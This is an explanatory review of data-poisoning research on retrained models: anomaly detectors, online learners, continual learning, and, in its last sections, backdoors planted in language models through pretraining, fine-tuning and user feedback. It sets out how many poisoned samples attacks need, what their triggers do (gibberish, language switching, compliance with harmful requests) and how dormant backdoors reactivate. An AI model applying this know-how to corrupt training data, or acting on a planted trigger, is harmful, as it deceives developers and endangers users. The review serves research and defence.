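Retraining can increase an attacker's influence if the operator selects unusual samples to train on. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies a system in which a drift detector picks out the new samples that differ most from what the malware classifier has learned. The operator adds these to the original training set and retrains both the detector and the classifier. The attacker submits altered versions of harmless programs, correctly labelled as harmless, through the third-party platforms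 that supply recent samples.

Suppose 10,000 new samples arrive, 50 of them poisoned, and the operator adds only the 500 most unusual to the training data to keep the model up to date. If the attacker has made all 50 look unusual enough to be selected, the poisoned share rises from 0.5% of the samples that arrive to 10% of those the operator adds.

### Medical classifiers

Many medical models classify patients, for example by whether a tumour is malignant. Moreira Costa and colleagues attacked logistic regression on eight two-class datasets, including one of breast-cancer biopsies and one on whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall. Their attacker added poisoned points at rates of 5% to 20%. The labels were fixed in advance, and the attacker chose inputs within the usual range of 0 to 1 to maximise the model's loss on the clean training data. The attacks reduced predictive performance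 on most of the datasets.

This makes the logistic regression result from the copied-row experiment less reassuring. A single row with ordinary inputs had almost no effect in that experiment, but an attacker who controls a larger share of the data and can choose the inputs can still do damage.

Moreira Costa and colleagues also tried to find out how much worse an attack could be. They rewrote the attacker's problem so that a solver could calculate an upper bound on the damage as well as search for good attacks. If the damage from the best attack found equalled that bound, no attack could do more. Their version of the problem gave much lower bounds within the time limit than the standard version, but certifying the worst case remained difficult. A hospital that tested its system against known attacks could therefore learn only that those attacks fail, and a proof covering all attacks of this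 kind may take too long to compute.

### Electricity demand

Power companies forecast demand from past demand, the weather and the calendar. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) simulates an attacker who falsifies the past demand data used to fit a standard linear forecasting model. The attacker picks $k$% of the recorded values at random and raises or lowers them by $p$%. Raised values make the model forecast too much demand, and the company can lose money by providing power nobody needs.

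For an ordinary least-squares fit, the average effect follows from simple arithmetic. Each forecast is a weighted sum of the recorded values, with weights that depend only on the inputs. If the attacker raises a random share $k$ of the values by a share $p$, the forecasts rise on average by

$$k \times p$$

Raising 10% of the values by 50% would therefore make the forecasts about 5% too high, and raising only 2% of them by the same proportion would add 1%. The attacker gains nothing from leverage, because they pick the records at random and leave the inputs alone. An attacker who could target the hottest days, which are rare and far from the others in temperature, might shift the forecasts for hot days by much more.

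This attacker has to change existing records, not just add new ones. Customers may find it easier to poison a model if a company trains it on readings from their meters. *Data Poisoning* (2024), an overview of the threat to power grids, cites work in which poisoned meter data deceived detectors of electricity theft. In theft detection, the people with a motive to corrupt the data are among those who supply it.

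### From a wrong prediction to a harmed patient

The dosing experiments measured only changes in the predicted dose, not the effects on patients. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated such effects in a study of privacy rather than poisoning. They simulated a 90-day clinical trial in which some patients got their starting dose from a regression model and others got the standard 10 mg a day. A second model estimated each patient's INR, and from that the risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

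The trial used the regression model only for the first seven days. On the first two days, patients took twice the daily dose that the model predicted. From the third to the seventh day, a standard protocol adjusted the dose to the patient's INR, and the trial scaled the result up or down according to the model's original prediction. After that, the clinic relied on INR measurements. No patient could receive more than 15 mg a day.

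These rules would reduce the effect of a poisoned prediction but not eliminate it. Suppose a patient needs 30 mg a week, or about 4.3 mg a day, and a poisoned model predicts 72 mg a week. The doubled starting dose should be 8.6 mg but would come to 20.6 mg, which the limit cuts to 15 mg. The patient would still take about 1.75 times the intended starting dose. The scaling for the rest of the first week would also be about 2.4 times too high, subject to the same limit and any changes the protocol made in response to INR measurements.

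Fredrikson and colleagues tested models made less accurate by random noise, not by poisoning. The noise was added to protect the privacy of the patients in the training data. With the noisiest models, the simulated risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed starting dose, despite the regular checks. Poor starting doses can therefore matter even when clinicians correct them later. An attack could have a different effect, because noise pushes some doses up and others down, while a poisoner may push nearly all of them in the same direction. Fredrikson and colleagues point out that overdosing and underdosing carry different risks.

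No published study appears to have repeated this simulation with the poisoned models of Jagielski and colleagues or Müller and colleagues. Both teams mixed poisoned points into a public research dataset and fitted models to it once; neither attacked a dosing system in use. Staff at the real consortium curated the records, so a false patient record would have had to get past them. These experiments cannot show whether a hospital that retrained its own dosing model on incoming records would check them as carefully.

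## Simulations of attacks spread over many retraining cycles

The experiments on dosing, loans and houses fitted each model once, to a training set with a fixed share of poisoned points. When an operator retrains a model repeatedly, that share changes over time and depends on how much old data the operator keeps.

### How the retraining regime sets the poisoning rate

Suppose an operator starts with 10,000 trusted records and receives 1,000 new ones a month, 50 of them (5%) from an attacker. Under cumulative retraining, the training set after a year holds 600 poisoned records out of 22,000, a poisoning rate of 2.7%. The rate keeps rising while the attack lasts but stays below 5% because the trusted records remain in the training set. A six-month sliding window drops the trusted records, so from the sixth month it holds 300 poisoned records out of 6,000, or 5%. Under incremental updating,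 the model trains on a batch that is 5% poisoned from the first month.

The table applies these rates to the worked example, in which the clean line has a slope of 0.4 and every poisoned point is at (1, 0). The attacker stops after 12 months. The window figures assume that the trusted records also arrived at 1,000 a month. The last column assumes that each incremental update moves the line a quarter of the way towards the line fitted to the newest batch alone.

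| Months since the attack began | Cumulative: rate | Cumulative: slope | Six-month window: rate | Six-month window: slope | Incremental: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45% | 0.28 | 0.83% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 0.02 | 5% | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| 12 | 2.7% | −0.09 | 5% | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| 18 | 2.1% | −0.02 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 1.8% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.38 |

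The model retrained on a sliding window is damaged the most but recovers completely within six months of the last poisoned record. With cumulative retraining, the damage is smaller but lasts much longer. Its line is still almost flat a year after the attack ended, and bringing the poisoning rate below 0.5% would take about seven more years of clean data. Incremental updating falls in between, and its recovery depends on how far each update moves the model.

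The attacker's timing matters more under some retraining regimes than others. If the attacker sent all 600 records in one month, the cumulative poison rate at the end of the year would still be 2.7%. The six-month window would contain 10% poison for six months and then none, and an incrementally updated model would be updated on one batch that was 60% poison.

### Gradual attacks on anomaly detectors

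Anomaly detectors, which flag inputs that differ from normal data, often retrain only on the inputs they have accepted, which keeps a sudden flood of extreme records out of the training data. An attacker can get round this by sending points just inside the detector's limit, waiting for retraining to shift the limit, and then sending points slightly further out. Security researchers call this a "boiling frog" attack.

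Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast such an attack can progress. Their detector averages its training points to find a centre and accepts any input within a distance $r$ of it. The attacker wants it to accept a particular input outside that radius, such as a web request that exploits a flaw in a server. The attacker's best strategy is to place every poisoned point exactly $r$ from the current centre, in the direction of that input.

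If the detector keeps all its data, the centre moves less with each poisoned point, because the average covers more and more points. Starting from $n$ clean points, and with no clean traffic arriving, $i$ poisoned points move the centre by about

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\right)\approx r\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Moving it five radii takes about $147n$ points. Nelson and Joseph had found this exponential cost in 2006, and it looked reassuring. But a detector that never forgets cannot follow legitimate changes in traffic, so Kloft and Laskov also analysed detectors whose memory has a fixed size. The simplest one stores only the centre and moves it $1/n$ of the way towards each new point, which is a form of incremental updating. Each poisoned point then moves the centre by $r/n$, and $i$ of them move it by

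$$r\,\frac{i}{n}$$

Five radii now take only $5n$ points. For a detector with $n$ = 1,000, the attacker needs 5,000 points instead of 147,000.

A window that drops its oldest point is less secure, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent. At first, the points leaving the window are all clean ones from around the original centre, so each replacement moves the average by more than $r/n$. By a similar calculation, the first $n$ poisoned points move the centre about 1.7 radii, and moving it five radii takes only about $2.7n$ points.

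Another rule drops whichever stored point is nearest to the new one, which should keep the stored data varied. In simulations of this rule with 100 stored points, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

Real attackers may need to move the centre much less than five radii. Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 types of exploit from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the limit. Keeping all the data hardly helps over such short distances. Moving the centre 0.18 radii takes $0.20n$ points if the detector keeps everything and $0.18n$ if its memory is fixed. In a test with 250 stored requests and the rule that drops the nearest point, the attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the requests.

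### When clean traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Kloft and Laskov's more useful result covers an attacker who supplies only a share $v$ of it. Each poisoned point pushes the centre outwards by $r/n$. Each clean point pulls it back, on average, by $1/n$ of the distance that it has already moved. At a displacement of $D$ radii, the two effects balance when $v = (1-v)D$, so the expected displacement can never exceed

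$$D = \frac{v}{1-v}$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the centre at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. To move it five radii, the attacker would have to supply 83% of the traffic. A simulation with 100,000 stored points and a 5% share followed the predicted curve over 500,000 updates.

This limit depends on the detector accepting all the clean points. As the centre moves, clean points on the far side fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back, and the attack can accelerate. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a rule that restores a safe version of the detector and suspends learning if the false-alarm rate exceeds some level $a$. The limit then becomes

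$$D = \frac{v+a(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-a)}$$

With $v$ = 5% and $a$ = 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

On the recorded web traffic, an attacker would need to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of all requests, depending on the exploit. (The paper's text gives a range of 5% to 20%.) For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Kloft and Laskov think these shares would be hard to reach on a highly visible site. On a site with little traffic, an attacker would need fewer requests, since 15.2% of the traffic is about 180 requests for every 1,000 legitimate ones.

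The attacker also has to turn each ideal point into a working web request. Kloft and Laskov built these requests from pieces of legitimate ones, which made them long and therefore conspicuous. In the test with 250 stored requests, the centre moved about half as fast as it would under the simplest fixed-memory rule, probably because the requests only approximated the ideal points.

### Choosing the moment to attack

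An incrementally updated model gives unequal weight to its training data. For example, if a model tracks an average by moving a tenth of the way towards each new value, the latest value has a weight of 10%, and one that arrived 20 steps earlier has about 1.2%. The timing of an attack therefore matters when the attacker has only a few poisoned points.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied poisoning attacks on linear classifiers that are updated by one gradient step after each example. They used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including digit images and a spam collection. Their attacker knew the whole stream and its order in advance, and could alter a limited number of examples within a fixed range. The attack worked backwards through the training steps, as in back-gradient optimisation.

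The attacker's goal depends on the setting. In the "semi-online" setting, the attacker tries to corrupt only the final classifier, as when an operator trains on a stream and then deploys the result. In the "fully-online" setting, the attacker wants errors throughout the stream, because the model makes predictions while it learns.

| Size of the training steps | Examples altered to harm the final classifier | Examples altered to cause errors throughout |
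|---|---|---|
| Constant | Mostly at the end | Mostly at the start, or spread out |
| Shrinking slowly | Mostly at the end | Mostly at the start, or spread out |
| Shrinking fast | Mostly at the start | Mostly at the start |

When a learner's step size shrinks quickly, later examples barely change the classifier, so whatever it learns from the first few persists. Wang and Chaudhuri found such learners the most vulnerable. They also found it easier to harm the final classifier than to cause errors throughout the stream. They attribute both results to the outcome's heavy dependence on a few examples. They suggest averaging many recent classifiers but did not test this.

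The attacks that exploited the order of the data did more damage than label flipping or an attack designed for ordinary training, except on a simple artificial dataset. Wang and Chaudhuri graph the accuracies, averaged over eight runs. The experiments are better evidence of when poisoning is dangerous than of what real attackers can do, because real attackers cannot know which examples will arrive in the future. The fully-online attacker in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) has less power because they know only the data that has already arrived and can add points only at positions fixed in advance.

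### Attackers who cannot see the future

How much does an attacker lose by not knowing what comes next? Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated this as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. At each step, the attacker sees the current model and the next training point and may alter that point before the learner receives it. The attacker tries to keep a running cost low:

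$$\text{cost} = \lambda \times (\text{distance of the model from the attacker's goal}) + (\text{size of the alteration})$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker values damage over small changes.

One of the two attacks plans several steps ahead, using points drawn from past data in place of future data. It carries out only the first step, then replans when new data arrives. The other attack uses trial and error to train a neural network to choose the alterations. It does not require a formula for the learner's updates, so it could also work against a system whose training method is secret.

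Zhang and colleagues report that both attacks came close to the best possible result on artificial and real data. They also prove that the extra cost of not knowing the data's distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the attacker has seen $n$ points from a finite set. That guarantee can require a lot of data. If the stream draws on 1,000 distinct records and the attacker gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the bound on the extra cost at 95% confidence exceeds the highest possible cost until the attacker has seen about 113,000 records. The experiments are therefore the better reason to think that not knowing the future hinders an attacker little.

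This attacker can intercept and change every record, which few outsiders can do. But the planning method does not require that ability, so someone who could only add records might also use it, with less effect.

### Accumulative poisoning

An operator who monitors a model's accuracy has time to respond to an attack that does its damage slowly. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang et al., 2021) describes an attack that does its visible damage all at once. The attacker first feeds the model poisoned batches that make it more sensitive to a particular later batch, called the trigger batch, without obviously lowering its accuracy. The trigger batch then ruins the model in a single update.

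A model's sensitivity to poisoned data can grow while its predictions stay the same. For example, a model with two parameters that predicts $f(x) = a \times b \times x$ gives $x$ both when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = 0.1$ and $b = 10$, so its accuracy is identical in the two cases. But one small gradient step changes the prediction by an amount proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the same bad batch would do about 50 times as much damage. This can't happen in ordinary linear regression, where the predictions determine the parameters whenever the inputs vary enough. The attack is therefore mainly a danger to neural networks.

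According to *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), the main difference from ordinary poisoning is that the attacker adapts the data to the model's state as training proceeds. That requires much more access than sending a few emails or loan applications. Pang and colleagues found that their attack was better than ordinary poisoning at getting past several kinds of anomaly detection and a limit on the size of each gradient. The attack relies on the damaged model going straight into use, so an operator could protect users from the trigger batch by testing each update before releasing it.

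### Poisoning a single task

More recent work concerns continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another, often without access to the data from earlier ones. This amounts to incremental updating in large batches. Even without an attacker, the main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the data for one task but cannot see the model or the data for any other task. The attacker applies standard image corruptions, such as blurring, and leaves the labels correct. In the "bait" version, the attacker corrupts only half of the classes in the task. The model can then tell the classes apart by the corruption, so it may learn less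 about what the objects look like.

The researchers split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third task. The network learned the tasks in order using Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which discourages changes to what the network has already learned. For comparison, they trained the same type of network on all ten classes together. The table gives the final accuracy on clean test images under the bait attack.

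| Classes | One task after another, clean | One task after another, poisoned | All together, clean | All together, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned task | 62.3% | 43.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| In the poisoned task | 50.2% | 41.9% | 93.6% | 46.2% |
| After the poisoned task | 63.9% | 50.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| All ten | 60.5% | 46.0% | 93.1% | 83.8% |

The attack harmed only the two classes of the poisoned task when the network trained on all the data together. When the network trained on the tasks in sequence, the attack harmed all the other classes too, especially those learned earlier. Poisoned images made up 10% of all the data in both cases, but in sequential training they were half of the images used during the third task, with no clean images of the other classes to balance them.

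A setting in LwF controls how strongly the network protects its old knowledge. In tests on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, raising this setting tenfold shifted some of the attack's damage from later tasks to earlier ones but did not remove it. The damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points, while the damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1.

The attack needs almost complete control of the classes it corrupts. On CIFAR-100, corrupting every image in half of a task's classes (5% of all the training data) was much more effective than corrupting 80% of those images (4%). A contributor who supplies a whole batch might have that much control, but someone who adds a few records to a batch from many sources would not. The attack was also much weaker against methods that store old examples and mix them into later training. Pawlak and colleagues caution that this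 comparison favors those methods, because the stored examples were certain to be clean.

An operator might not notice the attack while it happens. In continual learning, the images used to check a new task usually come from the same source as its training images, so they contain the same corruptions. Accuracy on the poisoned task looked reasonable on these corrupted images but was far lower on clean ones.

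### Rare and frequent attacks

A model might recover from a poisoned task if enough clean tasks follow. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when recovery is possible. They studied methods that fit each new task while penalising changes from the previous model. A method succeeds if the model's error shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks, $T$, grows.

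Attacks differ in how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the alterations are and whether they shift the data's average. Alterations that average zero make the data noisier without pushing it in a consistent direction. $M$ is the limit on the average squared size of the alterations to one task.

| Tasks poisoned | Limit on the alterations, $M$ | Shifts the average? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
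| A constant share | Any | Yes | None possible |
| A constant share | Grows at least as fast as $T$ | No | None possible |
| A fixed number, $K$ | Any | Yes or no | Error of order $K^2/(\epsilon T)$ |
| A constant share | Grows more slowly than $T$ | No | Error from the attack of order $M/T$ |

The proof behind the first row uses a very simple case. Each task supplies one noisy measurement $y_t$ of an unknown number, and the operator updates an estimate:

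$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\,y_t$$

The operator can choose each $c_t$ freely between 0 and 1. If an attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every measurement, the estimate approaches the true number plus $\Delta$. Choosing every $c_t$ close to 1 would prevent the attack from shifting the estimate, but the estimate would then never recover from a wrong starting value. From the measurements alone, the operator cannot distinguish an attack from a true number that is larger by $\Delta$.

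Noise without a shift is less dangerous because it averages out. The average of $T$ measurements, each with attack noise of variance $M$, has an error variance of $M/T$. This goes to zero as $T$ grows if $M$ stays constant, but not if the attacker can increase $M$ as fast as $T$.

For a fixed number of poisoned tasks, $K$, the guarantee relies on a check that compares the last two updates and discards both if they look suspicious. $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability that the check rejects clean data. The bound grows with $K^2$, so an attacker who poisons twice as many tasks raises it fourfold, and the operator needs four times as many tasks in total to return it to its earlier value.

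The attacker who sends 50 records at (1, 0) every month belongs in the first row. Those records pull every monthly batch in the same direction, so further months of similar data will not average the error away. The damage can still be limited without a guarantee. In Hu and Duan's example the error settles at $\Delta$, so an attacker who can shift each batch only slightly causes a small error.

Hu and Duan's error bounds apply to linear models when the attacker can alter labels but not inputs, and the $M/T$ result covers only a special case in which conditions stay constant. In experiments that went beyond these limits, they divided each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks and poisoned 10 at random with alterations that shifted the average. The check detected every attack, including those on a neural network trained from scratch. iCaRL, which stores old examples, withstood these rare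 attacks better than a standard method that does not. It did much worse under frequent noise attacks on CIFAR-100, so the advantage of stored examples that Pawlak and colleagues found may not hold when poisoning is frequent.

### Drift, feedback and human review

Operators retrain mainly because the world changes, yet most of these analyses hold the distribution of clean data constant. Kloft and Laskov assume that clean traffic always centres on the same point, which is why it can pull the detector back. Zhang and colleagues also assume a fixed source of clean data, as do Hu and Duan in their error bounds.

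Drift can reverse the ranking of the retraining regimes. Suppose that the website from the theory section publishes an average of reported values, with 10,000 trusted reports and 1,000 new ones a month. The true average starts at 0.40 and rises by 0.01 a month, and 5% of new reports are false zeros. After a year the true average is 0.52. Cumulative retraining gives 0.423, and a six-month window gives 0.470. The window is closer even though it contains nearly twice the share of poison, because the cumulative average still includes many old values. Without the attack, they would give 0.435 and 0.495. An operator who kept all the data to dilute poison would lose far more accuracy to drift than to the attack.

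Most of the simulated attackers can also see the effect of each step. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the detector's centre, reasoning that an attacker who observes the same traffic can estimate it. In their model, a less certain attacker could leave a margin of safety by placing the points at 0.8 radii instead of 1. This would reduce the maximum displacement by a fifth, and the exploit that needed 15.2% of the traffic would need about 18%. The attacker might lose more against a loan or dosing model that gives outsiders little feedback. Pawlak and colleagues' attacker works without feedback but has to corrupt nearly every image in half of a task's classes.

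None of the simulations includes a person reviewing the incoming data. In the monthly example, a reviewer who caught 40 of the 50 poisoned records would cut the long-run poisoning rate in the six-month window from 5% to about 1%. At that rate, the slope in the worked example would still fall from 0.40 to about 0.16. An attacker who knew about the review could choose less extreme points, which would each do less harm but get through more often.

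## Experiments on language models: share or number of samples

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train one to act as an assistant in several stages, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that each stage gives attackers another opportunity to poison the training data. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of example requests and answers. In training on feedback, it learns to favour the kinds of response that people rated highly.

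The last two stages recur after deployment. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers collect ratings from ordinary users and periodically update their models with them. Businesses also fine-tune released models on their own examples. Developers usually pretrain each model once, but they pretrain the next model on a newer copy of the web, which includes whatever strangers have posted since.

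In regression, the damage from poisoned points at a fixed position depends on their share of the training set, so an attacker needs more of them as the dataset grows. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining also assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which gives roughly the best model for a given computing budget. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the text. For the two smallest model sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text.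 They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

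The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table gives the calculated number of documents the attacker would have needed if the share had to stay the same.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
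|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

A percentage is therefore a misleading measure of the attacker's task. One earlier study poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of this length, roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed.

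Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack required more poisoned samples when they were concentrated in a few batches, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

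Fine-tuning gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reached an 80% success rate on the language switch at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the smaller dataset that is a poisoning rate of 5% to 9%, and in the larger one 0.05% to 0.09%. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{\,p}}$$

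where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $p$ the number of poisoned samples. Solving it for $p$ shows how near to constant the number is. A dataset 100 times as large, 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, raises the number needed for an 80% success rate by about 17%. (The 0.9 is probably rounded, because it puts the number at 32 to 37 instead of 50 to 90. The 17% doesn't depend on it.) Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

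### Why clean text hardly dilutes a backdoor

The likely explanation is that clean text contains no evidence against the backdoor. If a trigger phrase occurs nowhere else on the web, adding a billion clean documents won't add any examples of ordinary text following it. Similarly, in linear models, one poisoned point is enough to create a backdoor at any dataset size if it lies in a direction absent from the clean data.

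Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. But model size can't fully explain the result, because the number of poisoned samples needed stayed almost the same when they varied the amount of clean data for one model, fourfold in pretraining and a hundredfold in fine-tuning.

Most of the added clean data, though, was unrelated to the backdoor. In one fine-tuning test, the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Each dataset had equal numbers of clean refusals and poisoned samples, and only the number of harmless requests varied. The test shows that unrelated examples don't dilute a backdoor, but it doesn't show whether a large surplus of refusals would.

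None of this carries over directly to availability attacks on regression. There the attacker wants errors on ordinary cases, and every clean point bears on the same few parameters. In the worked example, the two poisoned points that flatten the line would lower its slope only from 0.400 to 0.394 if there were 9,998 clean points instead of 98. An attacker who wanted a language model to write badly in response to everything would presumably face the same difficulty, since all the clean text would pull the other way. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors, which are integrity attacks. (They call the gibberish backdoor "denial of service", but it leaves text without the trigger alone.)

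### Medical misinformation

An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical claims into The Pile, a public collection of training text, and trained models on the result. The false text made up 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000.

The researchers judged the harm by how often the models completed prompts with harmful medical content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase for prompts meant to provoke such errors, but doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 10 in 100 completions were harmful before, a rise of 4.8 percentage points gives about 15 in 100, and a relative rise of 4.8% gives about 10.5.

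The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks. These benchmarks average over many topics, so a few wrong answers about a few drugs would hardly change the score. An operator who relied on such tests would therefore have released the poisoned model.

The number of poisoned samples is probably a worse guide here than for a backdoor, because clean text about the same subjects contradicts the false claims. The amount of clean text varies by subject. The study's supplementary information lists terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure as the most frequent medical concepts in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines as among the rarest. Suppose an attacker adds 3 million tokens of false text to a corpus of 300 billion, an overall rate of 0.001%. If the corpus has a billion tokens on the chosen subject, the false text makes up 0.3% of the training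 text on that subject. If it has only 10 million, the false text makes up 23%.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output instead of its training data. Their method compares medical claims in the output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, with an F1 score (which combines the share of harmful outputs caught and the share of alarms that are correct) of 85.7%. From these figures, about 80% of the flagged outputs were harmful, though the review gives 81.3%, which doesn't quite fit. In everyday use, where harmful answers should be rarer than in a test, a larger share of the alarms would be false. The method also works only in fields where somebody has already recorded the right answers in a structured form.

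### Upvotes and downvotes

A user who rates a chatbot's answers has less power than any of these attackers, because the user chooses the request and the rating but the model writes the response. Hillel and colleagues tested whether such a user could still plant false information in the model. In their experiments, the attacker got the model to give the desired false answer some of the time and upvoted it when it appeared.

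The researchers mostly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. After training, they asked the model open-ended questions and questions with two possible answers, one true or safe and the other planted.

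| What the attacker wanted | Planted answer chosen, before | Planted answer chosen, after | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the attack prompt | Little or none |
| Belief in false financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little or none |
| Insecure program code | – | 53% | 60% of programs insecure |

A model that picked at random between the two options would choose the planted answer half of the time. The rates of 51% and 53%, up from 5%, therefore mean that the model no longer favours the right answer but has not learned the false one. The result for open-ended coding is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model towards something it already does occasionally, such as skipping a security check, than to teach it a new fact.

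For the animal and the news story, the model's open-ended answers reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the feedback. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, the planted content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers, but half of the examples were poisoned, and an outsider is unlikely to supply half of a popular assistant's feedback.

The training method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They describe the effect as comparable to the first experiment's, but they report 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for open-ended ones, far below the 51% and 65% under KTO.

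As in pretraining, the number of poisoned samples had more influence than their share. With false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the planted answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing the same way, while ordinary ratings concern other matters and so don't cancel them. This may not hold for a question that many honest users ask. If they downvoted the false answer whenever it appeared, their ratings would directly oppose the attacker's. The experiments did not include such users.

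### Whether later training removes the effect

An assistant is trained further after an attacker's text has reached it, and the evidence is mixed on how well this later training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and close to zero in Pythia. But the examples directly opposed the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot deliberately choose such examples, although ordinary safety training does cover harmful requests. Continuing to pretrain Pythia on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly.

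Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used a more realistic sequence of stages on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Training on clean preferences then reduced that rate almost to zero.

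The backdoor was dormant, however, and a small amount of additional poison activated it. In the smallest model, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 2% of the preference pairs made the attack fully successful on its own, but lower rates did not. When the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, swapping 1% of the pairs was enough to make the attack almost fully successful.

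Sanderson and colleagues found an even larger difference for another common design, in which the developer first trains a reward model to predict people's preferences and then trains the assistant to score well on it. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs achieved little by itself, and so did poisoning the fine-tuning data. The two together brought the backdoor back. (The paper also reports that splitting a fixed "budget" between stages beats spending it on one. It adds up percentages of two different datasets, though, so the number of poisoned samples was not fixed.)

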